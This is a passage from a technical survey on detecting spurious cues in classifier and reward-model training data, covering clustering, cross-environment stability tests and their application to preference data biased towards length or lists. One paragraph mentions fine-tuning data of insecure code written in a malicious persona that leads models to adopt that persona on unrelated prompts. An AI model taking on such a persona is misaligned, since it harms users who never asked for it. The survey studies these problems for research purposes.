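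*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) explains why a subgroup with a higher error rate should be visible in the model's representation, the numbers that its last layer turns into a prediction. If two subgroups with the same correct label had identical distributions in the representation, the model would make the same proportion of errors on both. A difference in error rates therefore means that the representation separates them to some degree.

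Suppose the two subgroups are equally large, and the model's error rate is 5% on the first and 40% on the second. If we guess "second subgroup" whenever the model is wrong and "first subgroup" otherwise, we are right in $\tfrac12(0.95+0.40)=67.5\%$ of cases. The best rule based on the representation must do at least that well. But a clustering algorithm also needs some gap between the groups, which the argument does not guarantee.

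A high error rate in a cluster doesn't prove that the model relies on a spurious cue. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subgroups that a model neglects because they are rare from those that are inherently hard because they resemble another class. Mislabelled examples can also form a high-error cluster.

### Clustering the model's own representation

Sohoni and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, took its last-layer representations, reduced them with UMAP, and clustered each class separately. Plain k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, so they divided the data into more clusters than the number with the best silhouette score and discarded any clusters that looked like artefacts.

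On Waterbirds, every run produced a cluster that held at least 91% of the waterbirds on land. But these birds could make up as little as 19% of that cluster, compared with 5% of all waterbirds. Someone who looked at 20 images from it might see only four waterbirds on land and sixteen on water, which makes the shared property hard to spot. Mixing in the other birds also hides how poorly the classifier does on the worst subgroup. Its accuracy was 97.3% overall and 76.8% on the worst cluster, but 63.3% on the true worst subgroup.

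The method found a group that the researchers were not looking for. In a skin-lesion dataset, 48% of the benign images contain a coloured patch stuck to the skin, which makes them easy to classify. The clusters separated images with patches from those without. In 70% of runs, they also split off a group in which at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy. The classifier did worse on images without a patch, and worse still on the biopsy cases. The patch is a spurious cue, but the biopsy cases were probably just difficult, since doctors had trouble with them too.

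Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, used the same kind of clustering in a method called PRUSC, which retrains the model to stop grouping images the way the clusters did. In their version of the skin data, no malignant image has a patch, so the group "malignant with patch" is missing from training. PRUSC still raised test accuracy on that group from 34.4% to 75.1%, evidently because some benign images had a patch and others didn't.

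### Adding labels and predictions

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, clustered embeddings from a separate, general-purpose model, but added the labels and the classifier's predictions to the clustering itself. For example $i$, let $z_i$ be the embedding, $y_i$ the label and $\hat y_i$ the prediction. With $S_j$ for membership in subgroup $j$, their Gaussian mixture model maximises

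$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls how much weight the clustering gives to labels and predictions relative to appearance. At zero, the method is an ordinary mixture model that ignores errors. As $\gamma$ grows, examples with the same label and the same prediction tend to be grouped together, whatever they look like. At intermediate values, a subgroup might consist of similar images on which the classifier makes the same mistake.

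Domino's developers tested it on 1,235 problems they built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each problem had a known subgroup on which a model did badly. Domino found the subgroup in only 36% of them, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

The subgroups were of three types: rare ones, ones with many wrong labels, and ones that arose because another feature correlated with the label. Only the last type involves a spurious cue. For that type, a much simpler method beat Domino's mixture model on photographs. It grouped examples by label and prediction, so that all false positives formed one group and all false negatives another.

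Several methods for repairing models treat misclassified training examples as the subgroup where the cue fails. This makes sense if one strong cue causes most of the errors. Le and colleagues point out that it doesn't work when a model fits its training data almost perfectly. Their baseline had a training accuracy of about 99%, so a competing method that needed errors had to use versions of the model saved before training had finished.

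Held-out data can supply the missing errors, and preference data would supply plenty. Singhal and colleagues' reward models, for instance, got between 20% and 39% of pairs wrong. But many of those errors will come from careless or conflicting annotators, and the errors will have no single property in common. Preference pairs also have no equivalent of false positives and false negatives, because swapping the two responses swaps the label, so sorting by outcome gives only two groups, right and wrong.

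The choice of embedding also mattered. With trained classifiers, general-purpose image embeddings did nearly 15 points better than the classifiers' own representations, but the difference was much smaller for subgroups caused by a correlated feature. Eyuboglu and colleagues reason that if a model relies on a feature, it must represent that feature somewhere. In Sohoni and colleagues' experiments, general embeddings separated blond men from other blond people far better in a dataset of celebrity faces, but led to worse final results on the other datasets. In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) instead clustered maps of the pixels that had influenced each prediction. On every dataset they tested, retraining with these clusters gave higher worst-group accuracy than retraining with Sohoni and colleagues' clusters.

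Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, ran Domino on medical images without giving it the labels. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and recorded only one. The subgroups revealed a large drop in accuracy caused by the unrecorded mark. Grouping the images by the recorded mark missed this drop. Raising $\gamma$ widened the differences in accuracy between subgroups, but past a certain point the subgroups lost coherence. On real skin images, the method found 738 lesions of which the classifier got only 5% right.

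### A test on text

*Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) reports the most informative experiment on text. It is dated, since the models were small classifiers of the BERT family, but it compared three kinds of clustering on the same tasks. The first used general-purpose sentence embeddings. The second used the classifier's own representation, and the third used that representation but allowed only one label per cluster. The tasks were sentiment in film reviews, with 35 clusters, and natural language inference, with 100.

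To test whether a cluster had a property that a model could learn, He and colleagues split it in half. They retrained the classifier with extra weight on one half and measured the gain in accuracy on the other, which they call *generalization*. They also measured *interference*, the loss of accuracy on all the validation data. The table gives averages in percentage points.

| What they clustered | Sentiment: generalization | Sentiment: interference | Inference: generalization | Inference: interference |
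|---|---|---|---|---|
| General embeddings | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Classifier's representation | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Classifier's representation, one label per cluster | 13.2 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Random clusters | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

With general embeddings, the errors were spread across the clusters seemingly at random. Clustering on the classifier's own representation grouped most of the correct predictions together and left a few clusters with high error rates. The 13.2-point gain for single-label clusters is probably an artefact. If every example in a cluster is positive, extra training on it teaches the model to predict "positive" more often, which helps on that cluster and hurts elsewhere.

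A third task, recognising duplicate questions, gave high interference with every kind of clustering. He and colleagues read the clusters and found inconsistent labels. "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" were labelled as duplicates, but a similar pair about whether life is worth living was not. The test result was a useful sign that more data of the same kind would not have helped.

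They then had twelve people write and label new examples for the worst clusters with GPT-3's help. Average accuracy on the ten worst inference clusters rose from 60.6% to 65.0% when they treated each cluster separately. But some of these clusters were tiny. In one, accuracy rose from 53.85% to 61.54%, which would be one more correct answer out of 13, or two out of 26.

### How pure the clusters are

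When the cue is already known, researchers can measure how closely clusters match it. The purity of a cluster is the share of its members that have its most common value of the cue:

$$\text{purity}(C)=\max_a\frac{\text{number of examples in }C\text{ with value }a}{\text{number of examples in }C}.$$

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports average purity for three image datasets, but no comparable figures exist for fine-tuning text. The paper clusters general-purpose image embeddings within each class, using an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. The last column of the table shows the purity if each class were a single cluster, calculated from the group sizes listed in the paper.

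| Image dataset | Images | Clusters | Purity | Purity with one cluster per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (cue: background) | 5,994 | 180 | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (cue: gender) | 182,637 | 1,089 | 98.2% | 58.0% |
| MetaShift (cue: nearby object) | 1,105 | 113 | 72.5% | 63.2% |

The CelebA result is strong. The Waterbirds figure is less impressive than it looks, because most birds of each kind have the same background. On MetaShift, the clusters average ten images, and random clusters of that size would score about 65%. Purity tends to rise as clusters get smaller, and reaches 100% when each example has its own cluster.

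Le and colleagues got similar purity on CelebA with far fewer clusters by using the representation of a classifier trained to recognise hair colour. With eight clusters, purity was 97.0% for hair colour and 97.3% for gender, although the classifier was trained without gender labels.

Faces may be an unusually easy case for clustering because gender affects much of the image, whereas a stock phrase at the end of a 400-word answer changes very little of the text.

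### Clustering preference pairs

Preference data should be clustered by the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair. Embeddings of single responses mostly reflect their subject, so clustering them would separate recipes from Python code. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one embedding from the other should remove much of what they share.

To see this, suppose the embedding of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is roughly a topic part $t(x)$ plus a contribution from each feature of the response, with $f_j(y)$ the amount of feature $j$ and $v_j$ its direction. Then

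$$e(x,A)-e(x,B)\approx\sum_j\big(f_j(A)-f_j(B)\big)\,v_j,$$

and the topic cancels. Pairs that differ in the same way should lie close together even if one is about cooking and the other about tax. Real embeddings are only roughly additive. Adding a list to a recipe may not move its embedding in the same direction as adding one to a poem.

The order of subtraction also matters. Suppose only one response in each of 1,000 pairs has a list, and that response wins in 800 of them. If a researcher always subtracts rejected from chosen, the differences for those 800 pairs point in one direction and the other 200 point in the opposite direction. A reward model that favours lists will get many of those 200 wrong, so they form the high-error subgroup. The researcher therefore needs to read opposite clusters together, and their relative sizes give the feature's win rate.

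*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) gives some indirect support for clustering the differences between chosen and rejected responses instead of single responses. In the internal representations of several language models, chosen and rejected responses mostly overlapped, so clustering single responses would not have separated them. Their averages were clearly distinct, however, and this gap disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels. The gap equals the average chosen-minus-rejected difference, which combines real quality with every cue that chosen responses have more of. Clustering the individual differences might separate them.

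No published study seems to have used clustering to find unnamed cues. The closest work clusters people. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) groups users with similar preferences to pool their data. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom a third preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones, and a third technical, formal ones. They represented each rater by the average embedding of the responses the rater preferred, plus one number for length, and ran k-means with three clusters.

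The silhouette score was only 0.199, and the agreement with the true groups was 0.443, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was easy in some ways, since the groups were told to prefer answers of different lengths (20–35, 60–90 and 40–60 words) and length was an input to the clustering. But it was one of 385 inputs, all scaled to the same variance, so it had little influence on the distances.

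*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) clustered descriptions instead of embeddings. A language model described the preference behind each of 18,319 comparisons, which gave 4,469 distinct descriptions. Clustering reduced these to 230, and dropping any that applied to less than 1% of the data left 21. This cutoff would discard rare cues. In the experiment by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues described earlier, biased pairs making up 0.7% of the data were enough to change how a reward model scored lists and bold text.

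Instruction data have no second response to subtract, so clusters are likely to follow topic. Topic clusters can be useful when the cue is in the prompt. A researcher could cluster the prompts and check whether the answers in one cluster share an opening or a sentence pattern that is rare in the others. But tools for text don't transfer directly. *CASPER* (2026) notes that EDisa, one of the few slice-finding methods made for language, works only with classification datasets and with models that encode text but don't generate it.

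### Cues that clustering misses

Subgroups that share a topic or vocabulary are easier to find than subgroups that share a manner of writing. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to recover known subgroups of online comments from the representations of Llama 3.1, using some human labels. A few hundred labels were enough for comments that mentioned women or Christians. Comments that readers had reacted to with "disagree" or "sad" were much harder to find, and some of those subgroups showed little improvement with up to 1,000 labels.

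In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) describe standard text embeddings as a mixture of stance and values with style and wording. They treat style as a nuisance and train it out. Someone looking for formatting cues would want to do the reverse, keeping the style and removing the subject matter. Another option is to cluster on a learned representation of unstable features, which the next section describes.

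Length poses a different problem, because it has no natural boundary. Suppose a reward model's error rate rises smoothly from 15% on pairs where the chosen response is much longer to 45% on pairs where it is much shorter. A clustering algorithm that divides this range will put the boundaries in arbitrary places. If the clusters follow some other feature, each will contain pairs from the whole range and have an error rate near the average. A plot of errors against length would show the pattern, but a person would only think to make that plot if they already suspected length.

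K-means tends to merge small subgroups into large ones because it minimises the average squared distance from each point to its cluster's centre. If a subgroup with a share $p$ of the data lies at distance $d$ from the main group, giving it its own cluster reduces this average by $p(1-p)d^2$. Cutting the main group in half reduces it by about $0.64\sigma^2$, if that group is bell-shaped and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation in its widest direction. With two clusters and $p=0.01$, the subgroup has to be about eight standard deviations away before separating it gives the larger reduction. Using more clusters makes the subgroup easier to isolate, but it also makes each cluster smaller and its error rate less certain.

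The number of clusters, $k$, can also affect worst-group accuracy after retraining. In Le and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, this accuracy was low and erratic with fewer than eight clusters and fairly stable with eight or more. That test relied on known groups, so it can't be repeated on new data without them. A cluster that appears with only one embedding or one value of $k$ therefore deserves suspicion.

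If a cue is present in every example, there are no examples without it to compare against. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) discusses instruction data in which every answer contains insecure code written in the spirit of a malicious actor. Training on this data can teach the model the persona as well as the coding, and the persona then appears on unrelated prompts too. No subgroup has the code without the persona, so clustering these examples cannot separate the two. Preference pairs in which the chosen response is always longer also have no high-error subgroup, but the average difference between chosen and rejected responses still points towards length.

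### From a cluster to a named cue

Someone has to read the examples in a cluster to interpret it, and two people may interpret it differently. One of the inference clusters in *Targeted Data Generation* has the label "suspicion v.s. fact". In one example, the first sentence says many Americans *suspected* that Communists had infiltrated Washington, and the second states the infiltration as fact. The classifier wrongly labeled the second as following from the first. The cluster's label fits this error, but the classifier may also have been misled because the two sentences share most of their words. It made the opposite error in a cluster named for formal and casual tone, where it missed that "He is very cocky" follows from "He seemed too self-assured". Those two sentences share almost no content words. Reliance on word overlap, the cue that Joshi and colleagues examined, could explain both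 errors.

The clusters alone don't show which interpretation is right. Testing each one would require new examples, such as pairs that move from suspicion to fact but have few words in common.

Clusters also need not correspond to separate causes. *HiBug2* (2025) found that, in image data, fixing one error-prone subgroup improved others that overlapped with it, and notes that there is no ground truth for such subgroups and no standard way to evaluate them. Bissoto and colleagues found chest X-ray subgroups on which the model's accuracy was below 60%, but none matched any recorded patient attribute well, so the records did not explain the failures.

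Some methods try to make the groups readable from the start. *CB-SLICE* (2026) extends the mixture model so that members of a subgroup also share labelled concepts and mistakes in predicting them. This requires a list of concepts, so it can only describe a subgroup in terms that someone has already thought of. Groups defined by an executable rule, such as "contains a numbered list", are readable because the rule describes them. K-means also puts each example in exactly one group, although a response can be long, flattering and full of bullet points at the same time. Sparse features address this weakness.

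## Separating stable from unstable features

Clustering can group examples by a shared property, but it doesn't show whether that property is a legitimate reason for the label. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, illustrate this with coloured digits. If colour and shape both predict the label, which one is spurious depends on whether the task is to identify the digit or the colour. The inputs and labels can look the same in both tasks, so methods that learn to ignore colour in the digit task would also ignore it in the colour task, where it is the correct basis for the label.

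Comparing *environments* can supply the missing information. An environment is a portion of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one dataset, annotator pool or period. A feature tied to the intended objective should predict the label equally well in every environment, while a spurious one should predict it better in some than in others. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) states this formally. A feature $X$ is *stable* if the probability of the label given $X$ does not depend on the environment $E$,

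$$P(Y\mid X,E)=P(Y\mid X),$$

and *unstable* if it does. This definition does not mention the intended objective, so instability is only evidence that a feature is spurious, and stability is only evidence that it is legitimate.

If someone has already named a feature, it is simple to check whether it predicts the label equally well in different datasets. If the longer response wins 620 of 1,000 pairs in one dataset and 550 of 1,000 in another, the difference of 7 percentage points is 3.2 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. For more than two environments, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, suggest computing the correlation between feature and label in each and subtracting the lowest from the highest. Because of sampling error, a weak but perfectly stable feature would still typically show a range of about 0.15 across ten environments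 of 400 pairs each.

### What a classifier gets wrong elsewhere

To find unstable features that nobody has named, Bao and colleagues use a method they introduced in 2021:

1. Train a classifier in one environment.
2. Apply it to the examples in another environment.
3. Split those examples into the ones it gets right and the ones it gets wrong.
4. Compare how features relate to the label in the two parts.

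If a cue is stronger in the first environment than in the second, the classifier will rely on it too much, and its mistakes will be concentrated where the cue fails.

Suppose two labels are equally common, and two features, C and the cue Z, are independent given the label. C matches the label 80% of the time in both of two environments, while Z matches it 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. When C and Z disagree, a classifier trained in the first environment follows Z, because the odds from Z alone are 9 to 1 and those from C are only 4 to 1. A classifier trained in the second follows C, because the odds from Z there are only 7 to 3.

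| Examples | Z matches the label | C matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Second environment, first classifier right (70%) | 100% | 80% |
| Second environment, first classifier wrong (30%) | 0% | 80% |
| First environment, second classifier right (80%) | 90% | 100% |
| First environment, second classifier wrong (20%) | 90% | 0% |

The first classifier's mistakes isolate Z, and the second classifier's mistakes isolate C in the same way. A feature that fails among a classifier's mistakes may therefore be unstable, or it may only be the feature that the classifier followed. The change in accuracy between environments distinguishes the two cases. The first classifier falls from 90% in its training environment to 70% in the second environment, while the second classifier scores 80% in both.

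### The two propositions

Two propositions describe this more generally. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of examples in environment $i$, with a label $y$ of 0 or 1, and suppose a classifier has learned the true probabilities $P_i(y\mid c,z)$. The first proposition says that its correct and incorrect predictions in environment $j$ have the distributions

$$P_j^{i\checkmark}(c,z,y)\propto P_j(c,z,y)\,P_i(y\mid c,z),\qquad P_j^{i\times}(c,z,y)\propto P_j(c,z,y)\,P_i(1-y\mid c,z).$$

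Environment $j$ is a mixture of these two. The mistakes give extra weight to examples whose labels would have been surprising in environment $i$.

The second proposition assumes that Z is independent of C given the label, that the labels are balanced throughout, and that each value of Z is equally common in both environments. If

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y;P_i)>\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y;P_j),$$

then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y;P_j^{i\times})<0\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y;P_i^{j\times})>0.$$

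So even if a cue is positively related to the label in both environments, it is negatively related to the label among the mistakes of the classifier trained on the environment where the relation is stronger. In the example, the covariance between the cue and the label is 0.20 in the first environment and 0.10 in the second. Consistent with the proposition, it is −0.25 among the mistakes of the classifier trained on the first environment and 0.20 among those of the classifier trained on the second.

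The formulas describe a classifier that samples each label according to its estimated probability, but a real classifier usually outputs the more likely label. In the example, this difference changes the numbers but not the signs. If the classifiers sampled their outputs, Z would match the label in 21% of the first classifier's mistakes and 79% of the second's.

The distinction matters more when one feature is the better predictor in both environments. If that feature is the cue, both real classifiers rely on it, and both sets of mistakes isolate it. If it is C, neither set isolates the cue. Suppose length matched the label 62% of the time in one preference dataset and 55% in another, while a measure of correctness matched it 80% of the time in both. Classifiers trained on both features would rely on correctness, and their mistakes would contain the longer responses at the usual rates. Comparing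 win rates directly would still reveal the instability, but only if someone thought to measure length.

### Learning a representation of the unstable features

The split into right and wrong predictions is tied to one task. To transfer the information to a new task, Bao and colleagues use another theorem, which compares two large batches of examples that the classifier got right with one that it got wrong, all with the same label. If the cue was positively related to the label in both environments, and more strongly in the one where the classifier trained, the average cue values of the two correct batches are closer to each other than to the incorrect batch's average.

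They then train a network $f$ to arrange examples in the same way. For correct batches $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an incorrect batch $X_3$, with bars for batch averages, the loss is

$$\max\Big(0,\;\delta+\big\|\bar f(X_1)-\bar f(X_2)\big\|^2-\big\|\bar f(X_1)-\bar f(X_3)\big\|^2\Big).$$

The loss reaches zero once the incorrect batch is farther away than the other correct batch by a margin $\delta$. The network never receives the cue's actual values.

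For the new task, which needs only one environment, the method applies the network to each example and runs k-means separately within each label, because clustering all the data together might group examples by label instead of by the cue. It then trains a classifier to minimise its loss on the cluster where that loss is highest, so that the classifier can't do well by relying on a cue that fails in one of the clusters.

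The training loss sums both directions, from the first environment to the second and back, but the theorem covers only the direction in which the cue weakens. In the worked example, the other direction would teach the network to separate examples by C. The main experiments did not test this situation. In the coloured digits, for example, colour predicted the label better than shape in both training environments. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, while shape matched it 75% of the time in both.

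### Results

The experiments used small networks for text and images. In one set, classifiers judged whether a beer review was positive about the beer's look, aroma or palate. The researchers gave each review an artificial word that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. They learned the unstable features from one aspect, such as look, and used them to train a classifier for another, such as aroma.

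Across 12 such transfers, which also included digits, birds and medical abstracts, the method averaged 79.3% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training and 56.4% for the best competing method. A classifier trained with the true cue values averaged 79.6%, so not knowing the cue lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. On the beer reviews, the clusters matched the artificial word almost perfectly, with homogeneity scores from 0.90 to 1.00, where 1 means that every cluster contains only one value of the cue.

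An added word is an easy cue, and every transfer used the same cue in both tasks. The medical abstracts had a natural cue, which was whether they mentioned breast cancer. On these abstracts, the method raised accuracy from 79.3% to 83.2% on one task and from 71.6% to 78.1% on the other. Bao and colleagues also tested celebrity photographs, with age as the environment, glasses as the first task and blond hair as the second. Accuracy on the worst group, averaged over 38 other attributes such as gender, was 84.9%, compared with 61.0% for ordinary training and 63.3% for Sohoni and colleagues' clustering.

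Reusing a classifier that had learned not to rely on the cue worked badly. When the researchers kept its internal representation and trained a new final layer for beer aroma, accuracy was between 23% and 32%, compared with 55.5% from ordinary training. A model can still represent a cue internally even if it doesn't use the cue in its final prediction, and later training can then make use of it.

The method can only transfer something useful if the two tasks share some cues. For preference data, this suggests learning the unstable features from a dataset with several annotator pools and applying them to one with a single pool, which nobody seems to have tried.

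### Comparing word importance between datasets

Another approach looks for words that a trained classifier relies on in only one dataset. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used BERT, an older language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They scored each word's importance by weighting the attention the classifier gave it by the predicted probability and summing the result over a dataset. They then ran the same classifier on a second dataset and ranked words by how much their importance fell.

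The method assumes that the second dataset lacks the cue. "Spielberg" may predict praise in film reviews but hardly ever appears in restaurant reviews, whereas "great" matters in both. However, the method can also flag genuine words of praise such as "delicious", which matters only in restaurant reviews. To remove such words from the list of suspected cues, Wang and colleagues replaced each candidate with synonyms and kept it only if the classifier's accuracy changed. For example, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned one prediction from negative to positive.

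People then judged whether each word really determined the sentiment. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that they judged spurious after each step.

| Dataset (compared with) | Important words | After comparing datasets | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews (Yelp) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews (SST-2) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews (electronics) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

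On film reviews, comparing datasets barely helped, and nearly all the improvement came from the synonyms. One reason may be that the importance score sums attention over all of a word's occurrences, so a word that is rare in the second dataset scores low there whether or not it is spurious. The comparison worked much better for kitchen reviews, where it picked out words such as "utensils" and brand names.

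The assumption is hard to satisfy for preference data. Length and bullet points occur in nearly every dataset of chatbot responses, and a stock phrase is likely to appear wherever the same few models wrote the answers. The method would treat a cue as genuine if it were equally important in both datasets.

### When more data cannot help

If a cue behaves identically in every environment, no amount of data will reveal that it is spurious. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a model in which stable features determine the label and environments differ only in how the label affects the spurious ones. In environment $e$, the spurious features are

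$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)}=\mu^{(e)}Y+\text{noise}.$$

If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same for every $e$, the stable features can't be identified at any sample size. A single spurious cue whose relation to the label never changes satisfies the definition of a stable feature, and a legitimate feature could have produced the same data.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition that is enough to identify the stable features, apart from rare coincidences in which effects cancel. With $d$ feature dimensions, of which $k$ are stable, the differences between environments must vary in all $d-k$ spurious directions. In matrix terms,

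$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^{\top}$$

must have rank $d-k$. Two environments provide one difference, three provide at most two independent ones, and so on, so this requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. With 20 features, of which 4 are stable, that is 17.

Fewer environments can be enough when the spurious features have a simpler structure. In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them stable, Zhou and colleagues normally used only four environments. When the environments differed little, their method selected the right features 20% of the time, the same as random selection. When the environments differed more, it found all the stable features. In their theory, the number of examples needed grows with $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures the difference between environments, so halving the difference requires four times as much data.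 A few very different annotator pools could therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

These results assume linear relations and Gaussian noise. Outside information can also show whether a feature is stable when the data alone cannot. For example, a researcher may know that a hotel's street number has nothing to do with its quality.

### What can serve as an environment

A useful environment changes the cue but leaves the intended objective alone. Preference data offer several candidates.

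The simplest way to look for unstable features is to compare datasets. The longer response was preferred more often in some of Singhal and colleagues' datasets than in others, so length looks somewhat unstable. But the datasets also differ in subject, and technical questions may warrant longer answers than casual ones. Some preferences even reverse between feedback datasets (see the next section).

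Each annotator could also be treated as a separate environment. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) similarly treats each expert demonstrator as an environment and looks for a reward based on features that are stable across experts. This assumes that the experts share a goal, which is plausible for a well-defined task but less so for choosing between two poems.

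Annotators can differ in the direction of a preference as well as its strength. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that people and GPT-4o both tended to prefer the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but people tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large. A single win rate for each group could hide this reversal.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, found that when people rated two responses as tied but an AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The preference for length looks spurious because tied responses are roughly equal in quality, and unstable because it varies by language. But the judges may also understand Yoruba less well and choose more randomly, which would bring the rate closer to 50%.

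Differences in label noise can cause the same confusion in any comparison. If someone randomly reverses 20% of the labels in one environment, a feature that matched 80% of them will match only 68%, and every other predictive feature will also look weaker. Bao and colleagues' theorem does not account for label noise, although their experiments with digits included some. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that preference training has this problem in particular, because rewards are more reliable in some contexts than in others. A useful check is whether all the features have weakened or only one.

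Environments can also be defined by which model wrote the responses. Suppose a dataset compares a strong model that often uses lists with a weak one that rarely does. Lists will predict the chosen response even if annotators don't care about them. In pairs where the same model wrote both responses, most of that association should disappear. This comparison requires a record of which model wrote each response. A later section describes what happens when models memorise the identities of the models that wrote the responses.

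Collection dates can help separate stable from unstable features, and they need no extra annotation if the dataset has kept them. Javed, White and Bengio (2020), in *Learning Causal Models Online*, trained a model on a stream of coloured digits in which colour predicted the label 80% of the time in some periods and 90% in others. The model's weights on colour kept changing with these shifts, while its weights on stable features settled, so high variance over time marked the cue. An ordinary model was right 85% of the time during training and 10% when the colours were reversed. After the researchers shuffled the data, the variance no longer identified the cue. Preference datasets often arrive already shuffled, and their order can't be restored without dates.

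If nobody recorded any environments, an algorithm can try to infer them. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that learns to divide the data using auxiliary information about each example. Inferring environments from a classifier's predictions alone is less promising. In Bao and colleagues' tests on celebrity photographs, a method that did this produced groups whose gender balance differed by only 2 percentage points, compared with 14 for the clusters produced by their own method.

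### Shared biases and real differences in taste

The comparison can miss a spurious cue when all annotators share the same bias, and it can flag a legitimate feature as spurious when people want different things.

A preference for length could easily cause the first error. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that in the preference dataset MultiPref, the longer response won 73% of the time when it was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Lamparth and colleagues note that annotators tend to choose the longer response across several ways of collecting preferences. If the rate were similar in every environment, comparing environments would not flag the preference.

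In the worked example, suppose Z matches the label 90% of the time in both environments. Both classifiers then follow Z and score 90% in both environments. In the version with random outputs, Z matches the label in exactly half of each classifier's mistakes, so its covariance with the label among those mistakes is zero and neither inequality holds. The result would be the same whether Z was a shared bias, a real sign of quality, or partly both.

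The second error, removing an unstable feature that is useful, is as easy to produce. Suppose beginners choose the more detailed of two explanations 70% of the time and experts choose it 40% of the time. Detail is then an unstable feature, and a model that learned to ignore it would be right half the time on pairs that differ only in detail. A model given the user's level of expertise could choose the more detailed explanation for beginners and the less detailed one for experts. It would be right 70% of the time for beginners and 60% for experts, so removing the feature makes the model worse for both groups.

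*Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes a dataset in which chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths overall, but the chosen responses for one group of personas, AI professors, are clearly longer. The paper suggests this reflects an assumption that professors want all the available information. The difference could be a real one in taste or a stereotype, but either way the relationship between length and preference is unstable across personas.

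*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) treats such differences as legitimate. In its model, each type of person has their own reward function, and the system infers a new person's function from a few of their choices. If that is right, stability should be defined for a given type of reader. Detail, for example, may be unstable across all readers but stable among beginners. A researcher could test this by comparing several datasets collected only from beginners. If the preference for detail still varied, differences between beginners and experts could not explain the variation.

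### Using unstable features for prediction

Discarding every unstable feature can also waste information. In the first environment of the worked example, predicting from Z gives 90% accuracy, while predicting from C gives only 80%. A classifier that ignores Z is therefore 10 percentage points less accurate there, but it is protected if Z's relationship to the label changes in other environments.

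*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows how to avoid some of this loss. The idea is to use the stable feature to work out how the unstable one behaves in a new environment, without any new labels. Suppose C is known to be right 80% of the time and Z matches the label at an unknown rate $q$. If the two are independent given the label, and the error rates are the same for both labels, they agree with each other at the rate

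$$m=0.8q+0.2(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{m-0.2}{0.6}.$$

If C and Z agree 74% of the time, $q$ is 90% and Z is worth following. If they agree 26% of the time, $q$ is 10%, so predicting the opposite of Z would be right 90% of the time. This calculation depends on the independence assumption, because without it C and Z could agree for reasons unrelated to the label.

This argument works when the label is what the developer wants to predict, such as the digit in an image. But preference labels are only a proxy for quality. If one annotator pool is strongly biased towards length, a reward model that adapts to that bias will predict the pool's choices more accurately but will be a worse guide to which answers are good. An unstable feature is worth keeping only if there is some other reason to think that it is related to quality in that environment, and not just to the annotators' choices.

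## Extracting unnamed features with sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* can find cues without anyone having to think of them in advance. It describes each preference pair by several features, and a language model can put most of those features into words. Clustering instead puts each pair in a single group, and a person has to work out what the group has in common.

The section on clustering treated the difference between two response embeddings as a sum in which each feature of the responses contributes some amount of its own direction. A sparse autoencoder estimates the terms of that sum by learning one list of directions for the whole dataset and, for each pair of responses, how much of each direction the difference contains.

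### From embeddings to described features

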